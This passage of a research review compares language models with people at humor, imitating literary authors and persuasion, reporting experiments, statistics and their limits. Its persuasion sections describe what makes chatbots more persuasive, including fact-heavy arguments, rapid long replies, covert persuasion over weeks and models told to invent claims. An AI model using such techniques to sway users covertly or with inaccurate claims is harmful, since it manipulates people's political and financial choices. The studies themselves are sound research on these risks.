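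For a tougher comparison, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, turned to Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a topic. They took 200 topics from two websites where people post answers and vote on them. Japanese raters then scored the human answers with the most, average and fewest votes, along with answers from three models, from 0 to 4:

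| Answer | Average funniness |
|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, serious on purpose | 0.98 |
| Human, top answer to a different topic | 0.68 |

The last two rows are checks. They show that the raters weren't rewarding answers just for being sensible, or funny lines whether or not they fit the topic.

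Gemini came close to a typical player on these sites but fell well short of the best answer. The best answer is a hard standard because it had beaten at least nine others, and at least 99 on one of the sites. The researchers had also picked topics whose top answers were especially popular. Each model gave only one answer per topic, with default settings.

A more elaborate system has come closer to matching popular human work. *AI Humor Generation* (2025) describes a program that writes captions for pictures in several steps. Its captions averaged 2.27 out of 5 for funniness, about 0.2 points more than GPT-4o's and 0.08 less than top captions from Instagram. The difference from the Instagram captions just missed statistical significance, but with only 32 raters, this is weak evidence that the two were equally funny.

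Of the four abilities, the case for machines is weakest for humor. In the studies of empathy, models usually scored higher than people, including health workers and trained volunteers. In humor, they have clearly beaten only amateurs, and their answers trail the ones people like best. The humor results may be out of date, since the models in the Oogiri test are from 2025 and those in the two comparisons with professionals are older.

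None of these experiments compared a model with a leading comedian. *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one*, an essay on the philosophy website IAI, says that no AI has reached that level and that humor may be one of the last skills in which people remain superior. The experiments don't contradict the first claim, but they hardly tested it.

### Picking the funniest joke

Other tests don't include human jokes. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo, Góngora and colleagues, 2026) describes an international contest in which 37 teams entered programs that write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for short animations. To keep the programs from repeating old jokes, the organizers required unusual pairs of words or references to recent headlines. According to the contest's website, MWAHAHA, members of the public and paid raters compared two jokes at a time, and the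 organizers calculated chess-style ratings from their votes.

Such ratings show how funny the programs are relative to each other, but not whether any of them is as funny as a person, since one would come first even if every entry were dull. The contest's most useful finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, which the organizers had entered for comparison, tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems scored at best slightly higher, by margins that could be due to chance.

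One of the top-ranked systems wrote 50 candidate jokes for each task and then chose among them. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026), which describes the system, argues that today's models can easily produce many plausible jokes, and that the hard part is knowing which one an audience will like. In the Witscript test, a professional comedy writer chose the jokes.

Models are still poor at predicting which joke a given person will choose. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nearly 5,000 rounds of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Choosing from ten cards, the models picked the same one as the human player in 13 to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% expected from guessing. They agreed with each other more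 often, in 21 to 45% of rounds.

These scores look worse than they are, because people's tastes differ. Always choosing the most popular card would match a player's choice 19% of the time, and a statistical model trained on players' choices reached only 20%. Still, the language models did no better than the simple rule, and they shared some preferences that people didn't. For example, all five chose cards with bodily humor more often than people did.

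This matters for research that uses models as judges. *HumorGen* (2026) ranks GPT-5 first among fifteen models because an AI judge preferred its jokes in 605 of 699 comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, also rank models with AI judges, but warn that none is reliable without careful setup. Some judges favored jokes from their own family of models.

Training on people's preferences can help a model judge humor. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), a model trained this way chose the funnier of two captions from The New Yorker's cartoon contest almost as accurately as Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. But the captions in each pair were far apart in the contest's ranking, such as 1st against 1,000th, and a comedy writer choosing among fifty decent jokes has to make much finer distinctions.

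## Can a language model write fiction and poetry that readers prefer?

Writing programs teach students to find their own voice, and many people think machines lack a distinctive voice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested this claim by having people and models imitate 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. Chakrabarty had co-written a 2024 paper whose title included the phrase "the false promise of creativity".

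### Imitating fifty authors

The human competitors were 28 writers aged 25 to 35 living in the United States. All but one had completed or were pursuing a Master of Fine Arts at a leading writing program, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers.

Writers received twenty excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what happens in one of the author's published passages. They then wrote their own version of that passage in the author's style, in 200 to 450 words. They chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per imitation. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 imitations.

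Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, first worked from the same instructions as the people. In a second condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further, separately for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's own words.
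4. They gave this copy the description that the human writers had received, of a passage they had left out of the training.

Prompting gives a model twenty samples of an author's prose to imitate. The further training used 583 times as much text on average and changed the model's weights, which built the author's habits into the model.

The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 college-educated lay judges from Britain and the United States. Nobody knew which excerpts came from a model. For each pair of one human and one AI excerpt, three experts and five lay judges chose the better-written one. They also compared pairs with the original passage and chose the one closer to its style. The majority chose the AI excerpt in the following share of pairs:

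| Judges and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges, quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay judges, style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but this overstates the result for the prompted models. Even if lay judges had no preference, about one experiment in six would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44.

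### Why the experts changed sides

The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted. GPT-4o did especially badly, winning 12% of its pairs, but it won about five times as many after further training. The training and computing cost a median of $81 per author. The result therefore depended on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Testing only the prompted model could have led an evaluator to conclude wrongly that GPT-4o couldn't beat trained writers.

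Further training seems to have removed habits that made the models' writing recognizable as AI text. In a companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the further-trained model. The more confidently it flagged a prompted excerpt, the less the experts liked it, but this link was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link among experts.

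The 82.7% in the first condition could overstate how much worse the prompted writing was. The experts didn't know who had written what, but many of them edit or grade student work and think they recognize AI prose. They may have rejected some excerpts for their clichés and others because they suspected a machine had written them.

In the second condition, GPT-4o trained on an author's complete books, while the people received twenty excerpts, although they could choose authors they already knew. So the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o learns a style more efficiently than a person does. This difference in material doesn't affect an output claim, which is only about the finished work.

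The task was also narrower than writing a story, because the instructions supplied the events. The researchers concede that writers trained to develop their own voices may not be very good mimics. They excluded the authors being imitated because judges might have recognized published passages or found them online. A model can thus beat promising young writers at imitating the American novelist Marilynne Robinson, but the experiment didn't test whether it would beat Robinson herself.

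In the Robinson task, a narrator longs for a berry, misses a companion called Sylvie and imagines a statue of a woman in the woods. The human version is chatty and hesitant, with phrases such as "I don't know how to put it." In the further-trained model's grander version, the sight of a wild berry is "an admonishment not to pick it". An expert praised this version's rhythm and piled-up images, and a lay judge called it very poetic.

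Lay and expert judges often wanted different things, however. Lay judges tended to reward flowing, easy-to-follow prose. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and looked for a particular narrator's perspective, exact images and a tone that the passage justified.

### How strong the preference is

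The companion paper describes the same experiment, not a second one with the same result. Both papers report 28 expert writers, 150 pairs in the first condition and 90 in the second, the same ethics approval number, and identical figures for agreement among the experts. The companion adds a larger panel of 516 general readers and an analysis of individual choices instead of majority votes.

It reports the choices as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text with probability $p$, the odds of choosing it are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of choosing the human text are $(1-p)/p$. The paper divides the first by the second:

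$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because of the square, the ratios make preferences look more extreme than the percentages do. A ratio of 8.16 doesn't mean that readers chose the AI text eight times as often as the human one. It means they chose it 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often. The formula turns all the published ratios into percentages:

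| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Chose AI | Further trained: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

With 516 readers, the general public's small preference for the quality of prompted AI text becomes statistically clear. The experts' preferences look milder here than in the first paper because that paper used majority votes, which exaggerate a preference. If three judges vote independently and each favors the human text 73% of the time, the human text wins the majority 82% of the time.

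The experts' preference for the quality of the further-trained model's prose is the weakest part of the reversal, and the evidence on style is much stronger. The 95% confidence interval for the quality ratio of 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI text 52% to 63% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts, each matched with three human ones. The safest conclusion is that trained writers found these excerpts at least about as good as their peers' work.

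What "readers prefer" means also depends on how much readers agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When experts judged quality, their agreement was 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the others. For general readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12.

With agreement that low, one general reader's choice of excerpt is almost no help in predicting the next reader's. The preference for AI is real as an average over many people, but readers didn't agree on which particular passages were better. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste and some from inattention, although the researchers required written reasons and excluded people who rushed.

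The companion paper cites an online New York Times quiz as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and a slight majority (54%) preferred the AI's. These readers chose to take a quiz about AI writing, so they may not represent readers in general.

### What the writers said afterward

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Before the interview, each writer received fifteen pairs of excerpts: ten pairs in which a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's.

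Many of the writers were shaken. One reported being "pretty horrified". Another, who had assumed the models relied on clichés, now found them competent line by line, sometimes funny and able to understand irony. A writer who had felt confident about imitating the essayist Roxane Gay began to doubt their grasp of language. Another went back to their work to look for something a machine couldn't mimic.

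After the reveal, several changed their account of what good writing is. One worried that they had judged mainly on readability and had chosen what was easier to read over what was new. Others now placed the value of writing outside the text, in the slow process of drafting and revising, in writing as a way of thinking, and in the human mind readers expect behind a book. Before the reveal, the same group had justified its choices by voice, imagery and insight into character, all of which are in the text.

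These writers had been defending an output claim and retreated to a process claim. The retreat may be honest, since they had no chance to mention process when they were judging only the text, and someone can value both good sentences and the experience of writing them. But they changed their standard after an unwelcome result, and a standard adopted for that reason deserves more suspicion than one stated beforehand.

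One writer said that writing may mix old tropes but also needs an insight through which something completely new appears. The text could still meet or fail this standard, but the experiment didn't test it because the instructions supplied the content.

The interviews may also exaggerate the shock. The researchers selected only pairs that the AI had won, so interviewees saw fifteen defeats in a row, which would unsettle most people. People had actually won most of the comparisons with prompted models.

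### Short stories and poems

Complete short stories avoid some of the problems of imitated excerpts. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones. Haoran Chu, a co-author of the research, said AI was good at consistency and logic but still weaker at writing engaging stories.

An August 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found that readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than stories by people. The 1,682 adults in the study each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes (*AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement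 (*If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes*, Il Foglio, 2026).

The large number of readers makes the ratings of these six stories precise, but the stories may still be unrepresentative, and three different human stories might have reversed the result. Even a result in which every AI story beat every human one would occur by luck one time in twenty if the two sources were equally good. For the same reason, the contrast with the 2024 result is weak evidence that ChatGPT became more engaging in between.

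Sears and Weisberg also had 905 other people read one human and one AI story on the same theme and say which one a person wrote. About 40% were right in one experiment, where the rest took ChatGPT's story for the human one, and 52% were right in another. People with more experience of AI did better, but people who read a lot of fiction did not.

Two experiments published in 2024 had already found a similar result for poetry. In both, non-expert readers saw AI poems and poems by well-known poets. In the first, readers identified the source correctly in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly worse than guessing, and they called AI poems human more often than they did the poets' own work. Readers also rated the AI poems more favorably for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

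Poets don't usually become famous through readers who read a poem once, without context. A difficult poem may reward rereading but confuse someone who has a minute to rate it, and that person may assume a machine wrote it because it is confusing. The lay judges' preference for prose that is easy to follow suggests the same explanation. These results support the claim that casual readers like AI poems on first reading, but provide little evidence about what experienced readers of poetry would choose.

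The label effect also appears in fiction, but it may not change what readers do. Abel and a coauthor gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. The AI label lowered their ratings, but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would pay to finish the story. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Readers' stated preferences may therefore not predict what they will spend their own money on.

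### Detectors and the prize disputes of 2026

In 2026, disputes about AI use arose at several literary awards, including the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a Harper's Bazaar UK competition and the Caine Prize for African Writing. These disputes are weak evidence about how well models write, because a detector's flag does not prove that a model wrote the text, and drafts and emails cleared the Caine winner.

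The companion paper's figures show why a flag from the detector Pangram can't settle such a case. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 150 human excerpts, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. At a 2% rate, it would wrongly flag 100 of 5,000 human-written competition entries. It also missed 97% of the excerpts from the further-trained model, so the lack of a flag doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

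Even a confirmed win would be weak evidence that a language model can write fiction or poetry that readers prefer. Judges choose one winner from many entries, so a single success could be luck, and a person may have planned, selected and rewritten much of the text.

### Sameness, and the length of a novel

A reader who likes one AI story may tire of the tenth if they all have a similar style. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom the companion paper quotes, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". The detector results also support the idea of a shared style. The prompted excerpts came from three companies' models and imitated 50 very different authors, yet Pangram recognized 97% of them as AI-written. It could do this only if the excerpts shared features that the human ones lacked. Similarly, ChatGPT repeats a small stock of jokes, and models' comforting replies follow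 a template.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite three earlier studies in which generative AI reduced the variety of creative work. One of them, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, found that AI made individual pieces more creative but the whole set less diverse. An experiment that compares two texts at a time can't detect that loss of diversity. The three studies concern people who create with AI's help, so they are only indirect evidence about stories that models write alone.

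The common manner isn't inevitable, since Pangram missed nearly all of the further-trained models' excerpts. But each of the thirty copies of GPT-4o took its voice from one existing author, so this doesn't show that a model can develop a new voice. One interviewed writer thought people had a similar problem, and compared AI's homogenizing voice to the effect of American writing programs.

None of these experiments asked readers to compare whole novels. The excerpts were at most 450 words long, and a 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times that length. A novel also needs a plot that holds together, characters who change for a reason, and details on page 20 that matter on page 300. A writing habit that readers don't notice in one excerpt may irritate them when it recurs in every chapter.

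Chakrabarty and Dhillon thought the models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative on their own, but expected that models eventually would. Newer models may already do better, and people can assemble a book from shorter pieces that a model writes. The companion paper reports that AI-generated books have become popular on self-publishing platforms such as Kindle. Sales of these books don't show that readers prefer them to human novels, since buyers may not know that a book is AI-generated and may care more about a low price or a favorite genre than the prose.

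The companion paper's cost comparison has the same limit. The writers in the experiment would charge $25,000 for 100,000 words at their usual rate per excerpt, while a further-trained model can produce that many for a median of $81. But the $81 covers only raw text, and someone would still have to plan the novel and select and edit the text.

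## Can a language model out-persuade skilled people?

Persuasion is easier to score than humor or storytelling. Researchers ask people for their opinion, have someone argue with them, and then ask again. The score is the change in opinion, so nobody has to judge how good the arguments are.

Early results showed no advantage for models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 IBM debating system that couldn't match the rhetoric of professional debaters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies still found AI and people about equally persuasive. But the results varied widely, partly because some studies used older models or had the AI write a single message instead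 of holding a conversation.

### Thirteen points in fourteen minutes

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, then compared newer models with much better human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Three of the experiments measured attitudes:

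1. A participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chat with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.
3. They exchanged text messages, typically for six turns and 14 minutes.
4. They rated the proposal again.

The unrelated chat was the control. People's answers can drift just because someone asks them twice, so the researchers counted only the change beyond what the control chat produced. By this measure, the AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points.

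Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Many could have guessed, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The experiment was therefore less blind than a comparison of two unlabeled texts.

### World champions with three weeks' notice

In the studies of empathy and humor, the people were often volunteers or crowd workers who had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues selected, paid and prepared their persuaders much more carefully:

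| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
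| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers in a three-week persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted for the policies they thought they could best defend. The top four persuaders in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI.

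For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

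The last two leads in the table were calculated differently. The AI's lead of 4.1 over the coached debaters is based on its result in the same experiment, while its lead of 4.6 over the debaters before coaching is based on its average over three experiments. Calculated the same way as the 4.1, the lead before coaching was 6.0.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the average hid a few individuals who were more persuasive than the AI. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's in the same analysis. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person well, so the researchers used a method that pulls individual estimates toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would have produced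 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

The chat rules did handicap people in one respect. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

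### Pennies for Save the Children

Changing what people say about a policy may be easier than getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, had found that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behavior, and that conversations full of information do less to move people to political action. So the fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children.

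The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The gap of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that interval and 2.3 times as effective at the high end. The sums were also tiny, and canvassers usually talk to people instead of typing.

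Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy. This fits the blind ratings of comforting messages. However, people who have just given money may simply think well of whoever asked for it.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found a similar advantage in investment decisions. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

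Most of the effect on attitudes fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

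### Slowing the model down

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote more than five times as much almost instantly. To find out how much of the AI's lead came from speed and length, the researchers added a version that had to write at the debaters' pace.

Delaying the replies was simple, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. So the researchers changed the requested length every day:

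$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already complete, and $\ell_t$ is the length to request next. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The formula then gives a requested length of (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the model's final average to 51.

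The slowed AI averaged 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points.

So the AI's advantage depends on how fast it can supply text, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the information in that text is what matters. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

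This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but weaker evidence about the number of claims, because the researchers didn't vary that separately. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with the debaters. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose their claims better or phrased them more naturally.

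The main result holds despite the tie. A campaign or charity doesn't have to make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before each short reply, so people will meet the full-speed AI. Which condition is fair depends on the claim under test. The claim that no machine will change people's minds as well as a skilled person is an output claim, and in text chat the full-speed result counts against it. The slowed version tests whether models argue better than people do in the same number of words and at the same pace. In that condition, the models were about as good as coached champions.

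### More claims, less truth

The idea that information drives persuasion came from an earlier and larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. There were no human persuaders, because the aim was to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another.

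- **Instructions.** The researchers tried eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could (8.3 points). Appeals to the listener's moral values and a technique that relies on sympathetic listening did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Personalization.** Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average, and never more than one.
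- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Further training.** Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. For two open models, one small and one large, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and always sent that one. This added 2.3 points on average.
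- **Conversation.** Talking with the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Frey and Osborne listed persuasion among the forms of social intelligence that would protect jobs from computers. The models were most persuasive when they presented a lot of evidence, though people often assume that a good persuader reads the listener and finds the right emotional appeal. In the later experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

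When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

However, the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no better. A model pushed to produce many facts simply seems to get more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

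A developer can reduce the danger by instructing a model to use only accurate information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, but this instruction made them far worse at promoting the conspiracies.

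### Against campaign advertisements

Political campaigns mostly buy advertisements and rarely send a debating champion to talk to each voter, so an advertisement is a more realistic comparison for a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with advertisements and found no significant difference in persuasiveness.

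*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points.

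For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the human video. The researchers used the result from the 2025 study instead and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker because the adjustment can't remove every difference between two separate studies.

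Neither comparison tests skill under equal conditions. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, while a one-minute video holds perhaps 150. If voters will talk to the chatbot, a campaign manager may not care why it works better.

The same experiments also complicate the idea that models persuade by supplying information. Telling models to use facts and evidence, in an instruction copied word for word from the *Science* study, made no clear difference on average, but it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. More facts may therefore make some models more persuasive and others less so.

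### People who agreed to talk

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude that "persuasion is no longer a uniquely 'human' business". They point out that people outside an experiment can avoid or ignore a persuasive chatbot and are surrounded by competing messages. They describe a second study, in which conversations about the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election moved support by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. People presumably hold firmer views about a famous candidate than about an unfamiliar policy.

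Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion has to wait for an opening. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three arrangements for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

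Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for the policy by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. These figures are based on how many people were for or against a policy, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale. The shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't weaken the finding that models persuade better than skilled people in a direct contest. But participants in that contest had already agreed to discuss a policy, and campaigns spend much of their effort getting people to do that. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues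 that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Even so, Simon cites an estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports an experiment in which a chatbot persuaded people less when they had learned that it intended to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which merely labeling a message as AI-generated didn't have this effect. Readers of comforting letters react more strongly to an AI label, perhaps because the author's sincerity matters more in a comforting letter than in a statistic about the minimum wage.

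The direct comparisons with skilled persuaders all used text. In an experiment described in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026), AI systems discussed politics by phone with 4,300 American adults. The main finding was that a male-sounding voice persuaded no better than a female-sounding one, which doesn't show how a good human caller would have done. In speech, a model would lose much of its advantage in speed, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Human persuaders might also gain from their voice, face or reputation, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

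Persuaders and participants in these experiments were also strangers to each other. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, Linch (2026) also counts building relationships, influencing crowds and shaping what people want as persuasion. A ten-word text from a doctor who has treated a family for twenty years, "Please get the vaccine. I gave it to my son", can have more effect than 37 facts from a stranger. No experiment has yet compared a model's persuasiveness with that of such a doctor.

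## If a model matches people on a test, was the claim wrong?

If the claim was an output claim, meaning a claim about results, then it was usually wrong. For example, if someone says that no machine will argue as persuasively in a text chat as a trained debater, a fair test in which a machine does so refutes the claim, regardless of how the machine did it.

The test refutes the claim only for the conditions it covered, though. Models have out-argued debating champions by text, but nobody has compared them in face-to-face arguments. The Topol Review's statement about compassion, read as an output claim, is wrong about many written replies to patients but has not been tested at the bedside. "As good as people" is also vague until someone says which people. In humor, for example, models have matched paid amateurs but not the funniest people.

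### Turing's reply to Jefferson

Claims about how a work is produced are harder to refute. Jefferson demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion, but readers can't tell from the words whether the writer felt any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds three ideas in his passage: that one could be certain a machine thinks only by being that machine, that a mind must be aware of what it does, and that thought can't be separated from desires and emotions.

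Turing first attacked the demand for certainty that a machine thinks. Meeting it would require being the machine, and by that standard nobody knows that anyone else thinks, because nobody can be another person. Instead of arguing about this forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

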